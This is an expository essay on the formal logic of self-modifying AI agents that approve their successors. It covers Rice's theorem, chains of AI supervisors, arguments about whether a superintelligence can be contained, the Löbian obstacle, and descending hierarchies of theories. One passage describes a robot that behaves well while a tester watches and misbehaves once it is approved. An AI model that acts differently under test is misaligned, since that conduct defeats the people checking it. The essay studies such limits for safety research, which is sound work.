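Instead of checking its successor itself, an agent could have a second agent, at least as capable as the successor, check it, and have a third agent check the second. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no such chain can provide a guarantee. A supervisor that observes only a limited set of inputs will miss a change that affects just one input outside the set. A supervisor that can represent everything the supervised agent might do is itself a general, self-modifying program, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it will keep supervising correctly. Adding another supervisor above it raises the same problem, so every finite chain has an unchecked agent at the top. Gumbau Mezquita directs this argument at proposals to have AI systems oversee one another.

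A proof checker avoids both parts of this argument. It is a short program that checks a proof about a program's text instead of sampling that program's outputs, so it can verify claims about infinitely many inputs and about programs far more complicated than itself. The theorem about chains assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself, but a proof checker can stay the same while the programs it checks change. Someone still has to trust the checker and its axioms.

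### Programs that a designer understands

Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but a designer can choose to use only programs it understands, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) note in *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle*.

The same point came up in a dispute over whether humans could control a machine far more intelligent than they are. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued from computability theory that total containment is impossible in principle. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge compared this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply and assumed that a superintelligent machine could run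 arbitrary programs as subroutines. CSER answered that engineers could build one that does not.

CSER also claims that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. This may be true, but programs that nobody can predict in practice turn up without such effort. For example, a search through small machines found Antihydra, a six-state machine, and nobody knows whether it halts. An agent that finds successors by searching through many programs instead of writing them therefore cannot assume that it understands what it has found, although it can refuse any program it does not understand.

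Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, goes further and disputes that Rice's theorem settles in general whether traits such as being moral or contained are decidable. There is little disagreement on the narrower point that these limits do not rule out verification in every restricted setting. Moser and colleagues write that their theorems concern the worst case and do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates in restricted settings. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses the same limits to argue against general guarantees, but grants that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

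### Machines that always halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this freedom to build systems from a finite set of components and operations proven to have a desired property. Combining them only in ways that preserve the property gives an infinite family of systems that all have it, so nobody has to check an arbitrary system afterwards.

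They also want every system to halt. A simple neural network always halts because it does a fixed number of calculations on each input. If its inputs are L bits long, a checker can run it on all 2^L of them and submit each output to a judge, a program that decides whether the output is acceptable. It takes less computation to run the judge while the network is in use and replace any rejected output with a harmless one. This filter does not solve the problem of successors, because if the output is "accept Y", the judge has to determine whether Y is a good successor, which is the agent's original problem.

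Guaranteed halting alone does not make a program's other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues claim that it does. For example, it is still undecidable whether such a program ever outputs 1. Their exhaustive check also requires inputs of fixed length. With both restrictions, it is even decidable whether a program is a winner in the chocolate problem. If every program has at most L bits and must answer within a set number of steps, only finitely many successors are possible, so a checker can follow every chain of acceptances that starts from X and see whether any program in those chains fails to say yes to chocolate. This could take far too long to be useful, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable question may still be intractable. They add that a system that always halts can still be misaligned.

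An agent can run forever even if its model halts on every call, because the agent can keep calling the model in a loop. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, show why limiting each step is not enough to validate a property such as always obeying the law. Their robots read their sensors and act in an endless cycle, and each pass takes a limited number of instructions.

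If a robot that does nothing has the property and some other robot, B, lacks it, we can build a robot that stands idle while simulating a few steps of a Turing machine in each cycle, and starts to behave like B if the machine halts. This robot has the property exactly when the machine runs forever, so no program can decide the property for all robots. If standing idle violates the property, the proof instead uses a robot that behaves like one with the property until the machine halts, then becomes idle. The robots need unlimited memory, or a link to an outside computer that has it. The theorem also does not cover properties that a robot could satisfy by delaying its misconduct.

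According to Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, testing the robot as well as reading its program does not help. Their proof uses a robot that behaves well until the tester stops and then misbehaves only if the tester has approved it. The proof holds even for testers that are not programs, as long as a tester gives a robot the same verdict whichever test it runs. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen recommend making robots correct by construction, as do Melo and colleagues.

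### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and the single successor

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. It concerns finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them, such as a record of which memory cell holds which symbol at each moment. A first-order sentence makes a claim about all or some of the objects, such as "at every moment, some cell is empty". A computer can check any such sentence in a given finite structure by going through the objects, but Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

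The proof again uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, one can write a first-order sentence that describes a complete run of M. The objects stand for moments and cells, and the relations give the machine's state, the position of its head and the contents of the tape. The sentence requires the run to start correctly, follow M's table and reach a halting state. If M halts, the whole run fits into a finite structure, so the sentence is true in at least one. If M never halts, the sentence is false in every finite structure, so its negation is true in all of them. A program that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore eventually confirm, for each machine that never halts, that it never halts, which no program can do.

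Gumbau Mezquita grants that safety in one fixed finite structure is decidable, but argues that this is not enough, because a self-modifying system needs a guarantee for whatever configuration it takes on next. An agent deciding about a successor Y, however, has one program and one piece of hardware to judge, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem leaves that question decidable. The agent also has to know that Y will judge its own successors properly, but this too is a question about Y. If a fixed memory limit applies to all later generations, there are finitely many possible configurations, and a checker could in principle go through them all.

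Without such a limit, the agent may need a guarantee that covers hardware of every size. The theorem rules out a method that finds all such guarantees, but the agent needs to prove only one, for one design. Such a proof can be easy. For example, the induction for the 300-bit counter works for a register of any size.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues from the amount of computation that verification requires. For the hardest specifications, checking even one finite structure is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for all such problems. As Gumbau Mezquita notes, this is also a worst-case result, so an agent may be able to choose a successor and a specification that are easier to check.

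Even an agent that chooses its successor well faces at least one limit on exhaustive checking. Melo and colleagues point out that exhaustively checking a computer takes a much larger computer. An agent therefore cannot exhaustively check a successor that has more memory than it has, which is often the kind it wants to build. To approve such a successor, it has to prove something general about the successor's program and trust the theory in which it carries out the proof.

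## Why can an agent that relies on proof not approve a copy of itself?

An agent that acts only on what it can prove has no general proof that a successor working the same way will take good actions, even if the successor is an exact copy and the agent understands every line of its program. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb, whose 1955 theorem causes it.

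### A parent and a child with the same rule

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the parent A1 and the child A0. Both have the goal G, and in this case both reason in the same theory T, such as PA. Each agent takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action will achieve G or leave things undisturbed. The second option lets an agent do something harmless when it sees no way to reach G. Building A0 is itself an action, so A1 needs such a proof before it can build A0.

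Let b be any action that A0 could take, and let OK(b) stand for "if A0 does b, then b achieves G or leaves things undisturbed". As before, □ means that a proof exists in T. A1 would like to argue as follows:

1. A0's motors move only when its proof checker receives a valid proof. So if A0 does b, then □OK(b).
2. If □OK(b), then OK(b).
3. So if A0 does b, then b achieves G or leaves things undisturbed.
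4. If A0 does nothing, it leaves things undisturbed.
5. This covers everything A0 could do, so building A0 achieves G or leaves things undisturbed, and A1 may build it.

The argument respects the Vingean principle, because it does not require predicting which action A0 will take. A1 can establish the claim about the motors by reading A0's program. The argument fails at step 2, the inference from "A0 proved it" to "it is true". That step is an instance of the soundness schema, and T cannot prove the schema.

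The failure is surprising because the agent's designers accept the same step that the agent cannot. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein points out that the designers trust proofs in T, since otherwise they would have given the agent a different theory.

A1 can confirm any single result. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that learns that another machine, reasoning in the same system, has proved some statement. The first machine can fetch the proof and check it line by line, which gives it a proof of its own. Weaver adds that the proof might be astronomically long, even if a short argument shows that it exists. A further problem with a successor is that A0 has not yet found its proofs when A1 has to decide whether to build it. A1 could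 stay on and check each proof as A0 produces it, but then it would supervise A0 permanently instead of being succeeded by it.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if a theory at least as strong as PA proves □φ → φ, it also proves φ. The theory therefore can't prove the conditional for any φ that it can't prove, and those are the only cases where an agent would need the conditional.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Such a sentence can be built in the same way as a quine. Let F be the formula "if filling the gap in formula number \_\_ with that formula's own number gives a provable sentence, then φ", and let m be F's code number. Filling the gap in F with m gives L, which states that if filling the gap in formula number m with m gives a provable sentence, then φ. Formula number m is F, and filling its gap with m gives L, so L is about its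 own provability.

The proof also needs three facts about provability, which hold for any statements ψ and χ:

- Checking: if T proves ψ, then T proves □ψ, because T can follow the calculation by which a program checks the proof.
- Joining: T proves □(ψ → χ) → (□ψ → □χ), because a proof of ψ → χ and a proof of ψ together make a proof of χ.
- Checking inside T: T proves □ψ → □□ψ, because the argument for checking can itself be carried out in T.

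Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □φ → φ | assumption |
| 2 | L → (□L → φ) | how L was built |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | checking, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → φ) | joining, from line 3 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | joining, from line 4 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | checking inside T |
| 7 | □L → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □L → φ | lines 7 and 1 |
| 9 | L | line 8 is equivalent to L |
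| 10 | □L | checking, from line 9 |
| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

The proof uses the assumption only in line 8. Lines 2 to 7 hold for any φ, true or false. If φ is 0 = 1, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, since a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

A designer cannot repair A1 by adding the missing step as an axiom. Suppose the designer enlarges T by adding, for each φ, the axiom "if the enlarged theory proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, the enlarged theory proves every φ, including OK(b) for every action b, such as burning down the building, so the agent's rule no longer forbids anything.

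In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe a less obvious way for self-trust to go wrong, which they call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it chooses. It reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will either press the button or have proved that a later version will. If such proofs can be trusted, some version will press the button tomorrow or later, so the agent need not press it today. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

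### The obstacle in the chocolate problem

In the chocolate problem, a program wins if it says yes to chocolate and accepts only winners as successors. Let X be a program that says yes to chocolate and, when offered a program Y, goes through all the proofs in PA one by one. If X finds a proof that Y is a winner, it accepts Y. If there is no such proof, X searches forever and never accepts Y.

X accepts exactly the programs that PA proves to be winners. PA can establish this from the text of X, and it follows in PA that:

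X is a winner if and only if every program that PA proves to be a winner is a winner.

Suppose someone offers X a copy of itself. X accepts the copy only if PA proves the left side of this equivalence. PA would then prove the right side too. Let N be a program that rejects chocolate. The right side applies to N, so PA would prove "if PA proves that N is a winner, then N is a winner". By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that N is a winner. But N is a loser and PA proves only true statements, so PA has no proof that X is a winner. X therefore searches forever and never accepts its copy.

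Yet X is a winner. PA is sound, so every program it proves to be a winner is one, which makes the right side of the equivalence true. A person who accepts that PA is sound can make this short argument, but X cannot, because PA does not prove its own soundness.

X does accept some programs that reproduce forever, such as the self-recognising program, which accepts only exact copies of itself. PA can prove by induction on the number of steps that this program never loses. X can therefore hand over to a successor that will never improve, but not to one that uses the same test as X to accept successors.

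The Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful, has the same problem. In the forum discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, one reader quotes a MIRI paper that discusses whether a Gödel machine that will by default become a second Gödel machine could instead become a version of that second machine with a very slightly modified proof searcher. To do so, it has to prove that the modified version will do at least as well. The natural argument is that the modified version will make only rewrites that it has proved useful, but this again assumes that whatever the successor proves is true.

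The example also shows that whether an agent can approve its successor depends on what it has to prove. An agent that only had to show that its successor would do no worse than the default could approve a successor identical to the default, because the two would act the same way. A1 cannot use this argument because it has to show that A0's actions will be good. Even an agent with the easier task could not approve a successor with a different proof searcher, unless it could show in some other way that the difference does no harm.

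### A chain of weaker and weaker theories

A stronger theory can supply the step that A1 lacks. Let PA+1 be PA plus the soundness schema for PA, extended to cover statements about an arbitrary number. For each formula φ, this schema adds the axiom "for every number x, if PA proves φ(x), then φ(x)". A parent that reasons in PA+1 can complete the argument for a child that reasons in PA, because it can infer that a statement is true from the fact that A0 proved it in PA.

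Adding only the axiom that PA is consistent would not be enough. Consistency justifies trust in proofs that something will never happen, such as "this program never outputs the valve command". If the program did output the command, PA could also prove that by following the run, and would contradict itself. But a consistent theory can still prove falsely that something will eventually happen. For example, PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will succeed. An agent therefore needs the whole schema if its child has to bring something about and not just avoid doing harm.

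The parent in PA+1 still cannot approve a child that reasons in PA+1, since Löb's theorem applies to every consistent theory at least as strong as PA. To do so, it would need PA+2, which adds the soundness schema for PA+1, and approving a child in PA+2 would require PA+3, and so on. An agent that uses PA+3 can therefore approve one that uses PA+2, which can approve one that uses PA+1, which can approve one that uses PA. This last agent can still act on its own proofs and approve successors as simple as the self-recognising program, but it cannot approve a successor that acts on proofs in PA.

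The chain still ends if the first agent starts infinitely high. Ordinals extend the whole numbers past infinity, beginning with ω, then ω+1 and so on. PA+ω is the theory that contains the axioms of PA+n for every whole number n. An agent that uses PA+ω can approve a child that uses any particular PA+n, but it has to settle on some n, and after that only n more handovers are possible. It can't leave the choice of n to the child, because a child free to use any PA+n would in effect be using PA+ω itself, and Löb's theorem rules out approving that.

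Starting from a larger ordinal only postpones the problem. A chain of agents that starts at ω+ω can step down to some ω+n, then in n steps to ω, then to some whole number m, and then in m steps to 0. Both n and m can be arbitrarily large, but the chain is finite whichever numbers the agents choose. The same is true for any starting ordinal, because every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

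The limited number of generations may not matter much by itself, because an agent that started with PA+n for an enormous n would never run out in practice. But each child must be logically weaker than its parent, even though the point of building a successor is usually to get a better one. No agent in the chain can approve a child that has learned to accept a new axiom as strong as those its parent uses.

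Goodstein sequences illustrate the strength that an agent loses at the bottom of the chain. To start one, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1 again, and continue. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60 and takes more than 2^402,653,211 steps to reach 0. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that PA cannot prove this.

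PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, though it can prove that the sequence from any particular starting number reaches 0. It can even prove that it has such a proof for every starting number. But it cannot go from "for every x, PA proves that the sequence from x reaches 0" to "for every x, the sequence from x reaches 0". PA+1 can, because it includes the soundness schema for PA, and so it proves the theorem. Suppose a proposed successor runs through a Goodstein sequence before it answers any question. An agent that uses PA+1 can prove that this successor always answers, but the agent's child, which uses PA, cannot.

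### How this differs from Rice's limit

Rice's theorem limits what a checker can learn about the behaviour of arbitrary programs. The Löbian obstacle remains even when the agent understands the program it is checking. A1 knows how A0 works, that A0 acts only on valid proofs, and which axioms those proofs start from, but it still cannot conclude that A0's actions will be good.

Restricting the agent to programs it understands doesn't help, because the successor it can't approve is the one it understands best. Adding axioms does help. The single axiom schema that PA+1 adds to PA is enough to prove that X, the proof-searching program in the chocolate problem, is a winner, whereas no added axioms produce a program that decides halting for all programs. The Löbian obstacle limits what a theory can prove about itself, so an outsider with a stronger theory can approve the successor that the agent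 cannot.

The two limits also differ in which successors they exclude. An agent that requires proofs rejects some good programs, but it can replace some of these with others that do the same job. The Löbian obstacle excludes every successor that the agent would have to trust because of how that successor reasons.

Both limits come from diagonalisation, the method of building an object that refers to itself and then working out what a general rule implies about it. In the halting problem, the program D reverses the checker's verdict on its own text, which produces a contradiction. The sentence L in Löb's proof also refers to itself, but without the reversal, so the result is a proof instead. In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein adds two more examples, Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently powerful formal language cannot define which of its own sentences are true and Georg Cantor's proof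 that some infinite sets are larger than others.

An agent cannot easily avoid self-reference, because it has to reason about its own future behaviour. MIRI gave this as the reason so many of its papers cite Löb's theorem. The theorem is a simple case of what happens when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

### Does it help to limit the length of proofs?

Real agents cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Suppose that A0 considers only proofs of at most k characters, and write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters". This seems to remove the obstacle, because PA can prove □ₖφ → φ for any fixed k and φ. There are only finitely many texts of at most k characters. If one of them is a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and the conditional follows. If none of them is, PA can prove that □ₖφ is false by checking each text, and the conditional again follows.

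Examining every text within the limit makes the proof very long, though. With an alphabet of 100 characters and a limit of 1,000, there are more than 10^2,000 texts to examine. A parent that used this method would need a far higher limit than its child, so the limits would shrink with each generation, just as the theories got weaker in the chain from PA+3 to PA. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out that when a search for a short proof fails, the system can prove that it failed, but that proof need not be short.

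For a particular k there are cleverer proofs than going through every text. An agent that means to keep improving, however, would want a single argument that works for every limit, since its successors will have more time and memory than it has. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem that applies to such arguments. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k. In its simplest form, the theorem reads:

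if PA proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all sufficiently large k, then PA proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k.

The proof follows the same steps as Löb's, but also counts the characters used at each step. The sentence that corresponds to L now mentions k, and the length of its proof grows only about as fast as the number of digits in k. The extra characters may not fit within the limit when k is small, but they do when k is large, which is why the theorem requires k to be sufficiently large.

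If Peano arithmetic (PA) could prove in one argument that children with large limits on proof length prove only true statements, it would also prove that a harmful action is OK for all of them. Limiting the length of proofs therefore helps an agent approve a child with a particular, smaller limit, but gives it no general reason to trust agents of its own kind.

Critch's theorem has a welcome consequence in game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that play this game after reading each other's source code. One of them, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When DupocBot plays against itself, one might expect both copies to defect, because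 each copy's proof would seem to require a proof about the other, without end.

Both copies cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be the statement that DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, written □ₖp(k), DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. So □ₖp(k) → p(k) holds for every k, and PA can prove this from the program's code. By the bounded theorem, PA then proves p(k) for all large k, with a proof short enough for DupocBot to find. Andrew Critch and others had already established this result. Duclaux and colleagues derived it again in a system based on PA and checked it with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs.

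The same theorem lets DupocBot cooperate with its copy and stops A1 from approving A0. DupocBot's program makes p(k) true once there is a proof of it, so the step from proof to truth needs no further assumption. A0 takes an action once it has a proof that the action is OK, but the proof does not make the action OK. Whether the action achieves G depends on the world, so to approve A0, A1 would have to know that what T proves about the world is true.

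### Is a safety proof for each change enough?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not expect this difficulty to block AI, and they study it in a deliberately simple setting. In his forum announcement of the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky concedes that its logic is a poor fit for most real environments outside a computer chip, and he denies that the aim is absolute safety. The worry is that if each self-modification carries an independent risk of disaster, the risks add up over a long series. In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein says that a risk below one in 100 billion at each rewrite would be sufficient, though not strictly necessary, for 99 per cent odds of keeping the same goals through billions of rewrites. Fallenstein considers machine-checked proof the only known way to be that confident.

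In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI argued in a forum post, *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, that MIRI was finding results that others had overlooked. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford who worked on program verification, replied in the comments that Löb's theorem was the wrong place to look. He wrote that people predict their own future behaviour well enough without running into the theorem, and that engineers routinely prove facts about programs although the general problem is undecidable.

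Paul Christiano replied that even if humans can reason that "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", nobody has a formal account of such reasoning. Fallenstein called the example of program verification "pretty terrible" because it addresses a misreading of Rice's theorem, not an argument from Löb's theorem.

Steinhardt then described how a program could safely replace the routine that chooses its actions. It could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces and make a table of every transition between them that might be possible. A computer can then check the new routine against the table by ordinary methods. More generally, Steinhardt said, the program could require a proof of safety for every proposed change. This would exclude safe changes that can't be proved safe, but he did not consider that much of a loss.

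Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work began with demanding a proof for each change, and that unprovable but safe changes were not the concern. Steinhardt expected his program to stay safe because it would accept only changes proven safe, and such changes are in fact safe. That reasoning is sound, but the program needs to use it too when it builds a successor that also demands proofs. Fallenstein imagined a series of a million systems, each designed by the one before. Nobody at the start could understand the last system in detail, so the argument for its safety has to be that each system builds only safe ones. The first system has to be able to make that argument too.

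Fallenstein was right about the logic. Requiring a proof for each change keeps the agent safe if its theory is sound, but "safe" has to cover what the successor will later accept, and the direct way to prove that requires the step that Löb's theorem blocks. Steinhardt's table works for a new routine whose effects fit into the table, but it does not by itself handle a routine that will design further routines by methods nobody has yet thought of.

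Steinhardt's stronger complaint was about whether agents will need such proofs in practice. He said that the arguments began to look "really fishy" when he thought about concrete cases, and that MIRI had not produced any. Fallenstein conceded that the only examples were toy models, because nobody could write down a generally intelligent agent for the real world, even without the obstacle.

Another commenter described a robot that bakes cakes in a box containing a red button that kills a puppy when pressed. A safety module vetoes any action with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The robot proposes to replace a slow sorting routine in its own program with a faster one, and the commenter asked whether the module would really refuse. If the module only has to show that the rewrite adds no danger, it can prove that both routines sort correctly and that the new one takes less time,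 and approve the change without assuming its own soundness. If it has to show that the rewritten robot will never press the button, it has to rely on the judgement of the new program's safety module, which is a copy of itself.

Towards the end, Fallenstein suggested that they still disagreed because Steinhardt thought the example of human reasoning made it likely that there was a kind of reasoning, closer to a person's than to formal logic, that avoided Löb's theorem and was still safe enough for an agent that rewrites itself. Steinhardt said this was essentially right. Fallenstein thought it possible but not very likely, and considered it more promising to look for something close to ordinary logic that avoided the theorem.

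## Which logical devices let such an agent approve copies, and at what price?

Logicians and MIRI's researchers have found several ways for an agent that acts on proofs to approve copies of itself despite Löb's theorem. Each has a cost, such as a false belief about mathematics or a narrower range of goals. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ask four things of a full solution:

1. Indefinite tiling: the chain of successors can go on forever, and its members do not get steadily weaker.
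2. Coherent general belief: an agent that proves "for every n, I can prove φ(n)" also proves "for every n, φ(n)".
3. Trust in its own program: an agent that proves its own search would find a proof of φ can act on φ without running the search.
4. Equal trust in an outside copy: if a copy of the agent's reasoning runs somewhere else in the world, the agent relies on the copy's proofs as it relies on its own.

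No consistent theory that contains PA and has axioms a program can recognise can meet the second requirement. Weaver gives a short proof. Let φ(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in this theory". The theory can prove that, for every n, it proves φ(n). If n encodes no such proof, the theory can prove this through a finite check of n. If n does encode one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). Coherent general belief would then let the theory conclude that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. That would be a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. A device built on PA can therefore only approximate the second requirement.

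### An endless descent

The chain of ever weaker theories always ends, however strong the first theory is. A sequence with no last member would avoid this. One theory trusts another if it proves the other's soundness schema. In the simplest endless sequence, Tₙ is PA plus the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, so each theory trusts the next. Although each theory is defined in terms of the next, exactly one sequence fits the definition. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon, 2013) presents the proof, which is by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein.

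Every theory in that sequence is inconsistent. Let Φ be the statement "every theory in the sequence proves 0 = 1", and suppose that PA proves Φ. Each Tₙ contains PA, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1. Tₙ also proves that if Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1, so Tₙ proves 0 = 1. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □Φ → Φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves Φ.

Marcello Herreshoff repaired the sequence by making the trust conditional. In the new version, Tₙ is PA plus the following axiom for each formula φ:

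if n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in set theory, then for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

If set theory is consistent, no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in it, and PA can prove this for any particular n. Each theory therefore trusts the next. But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for all n, because that would amount to proving set theory consistent. The argument that defeated the simple version relies on that general statement, so it fails here.

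The proof that the new theories are consistent works inside ZFC and starts by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC. The condition fails at n, so Tₙ adds nothing to PA. Then Tₙ₋₁ amounts to PA+1, Tₙ₋₂ to PA+2, and so on down to T₀, which amounts to PA+n. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent. It therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".

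We can show from outside ZFC that if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that it was, and from that prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC can do this only if it is inconsistent. The later theories are then also consistent, because each theory trusts the next and would inherit any contradiction in it.

An agent that reasons in T₀ can thus build one that reasons in T₁, and so on forever, and every agent in the chain has at least PA to work with. The drawback is that they all believe that ZFC is inconsistent. To see why, let Φ now be "every theory in the sequence proves that ZFC is inconsistent", and suppose again that PA proves Φ. Then Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Tₙ also proves that either n encodes a contradiction in ZFC or what Tₙ₊₁ proves about ZFC is true. ZFC is inconsistent in both cases, so Tₙ proves that it is.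 This argument can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves Φ.

The false belief that ZFC contains a contradiction is hard to catch by calculation, because the agent can prove of each particular number that it does not encode the contradiction. But the belief could still do harm. Suppose the agent's goal is that someone opens a valve. It can prove that it will achieve this goal by searching for a contradiction in ZFC and opening the valve when it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, it will never find one, so it will never open the valve.

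### How much trust can descend forever

Albert Visser had already built such a sequence in 1988. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, present it in a form that uses the same condition about proofs in set theory. They also cite a theorem of Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh which implies that nobody can remove the false belief while keeping the whole soundness schema.

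Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, …", where a calculation settles the part after the quantifiers. Every sound theory is 2-consistent. If one theory in Herreshoff's sequence were sound, all the later ones would form a sequence that the theorem rules out. So every theory in Herreshoff's sequence proves something false, and the same is true of any other endless sequence with full trust that a program can list.

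A weaker form of trust allows all the theories to be sound. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a version found with Paul Christiano. It replaces the soundness schema with the statement that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and keeps the condition about set theory. If ZFC is consistent, the added axioms are all true. But trust in consistency alone is enough only for goals that require something never to happen. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", provided that a limited calculation can settle whether the world still exists at a given time.

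Each theory in this version is strictly weaker than the one before, because its predecessor can prove its consistency and it cannot. Fallenstein points out that the loss is slight. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which never rises along the sequence. Ordinals cannot keep falling forever, which is also why the chain from PA+ω ends. From some point on, then, all the theories have the same ordinal, and the agent loses no more strength by this measure.

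The limit lies between this version and Herreshoff's. According to Łełyk and Walsh, a program can list an endless sequence of theories, each of which is 1-consistent and proves the next 1-consistent. A 1-consistent theory is consistent, and its proofs that a search will halt can also be trusted. Even for plain consistency, though, PA cannot prove in one statement that every theory in the sequence proves the next consistent. An agent reasoning in PA can therefore check any one of these links without being able to prove that all of them hold.

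The forum post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* proposes a similar descending sequence of truth predicates, each of which applies to sentences that use later ones. This turned out to imply the simple sequence of theories, which is inconsistent.

### A constant with no fixed value

In an earlier forum post, *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012), Fallenstein proposed a way for all generations to use the same theory, which can stand for any level of the hierarchy PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on. Fallenstein called the method parametric polymorphism, after the programming technique of writing one piece of code for many types of data.

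The method adds to the language of PA a constant κ, which names a whole number without fixing which one. Let P be the theory that consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom:

if κ > 0, then for every x, if P proves φ(x), then φ(x) is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Like the soundness schema, this axiom of P refers to P's own proofs, but its conclusion differs slightly from what P proved. If P proves that a program is safe for κ steps, the axiom yields only that the program is safe for κ − 1 steps.

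All theorems of P are true whichever number κ stands for. *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, Fallenstein's follow-up post, shows this by induction:

- If κ is 0, the added axioms say nothing, because their condition κ > 0 fails.
- Suppose that all theorems of P are true when κ is k, and let κ now be k + 1. If P proves φ(x), then φ(x) is true for the value k, by assumption. That value is κ − 1, so the axiom is true.

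The first version of the follow-up post did not allow the variable x in the axioms, and Fallenstein noticed that without it the agent might not be able to approve itself. The agent needs a general statement about all the programs it might accept, and x stands for those programs.

Fallenstein's own example was a game in which each program could double a score, stop, or destroy itself. The chocolate problem works the same way. Let X be a program that says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if P proves "Y does not lose within κ steps". To accept its own copy, X needs a proof in P that X does not lose within κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, X does not lose in the first step because it says yes to chocolate. If X accepts some Y, then P proves that Y does not lose within κ steps, so by the axiom Y does not lose within κ − 1 steps. Accepting Y takes one step, so X does not lose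 within κ steps.

X is also in fact a winner. If P proves that Y does not lose within κ steps, this is true for every value of κ, so Y never loses. X also accepts some programs that aren't exact copies. The program in Fallenstein's game searches a fixed, enormous number of theorems, and it accepts a variant that searches more, because the argument requires only that a proof exists.

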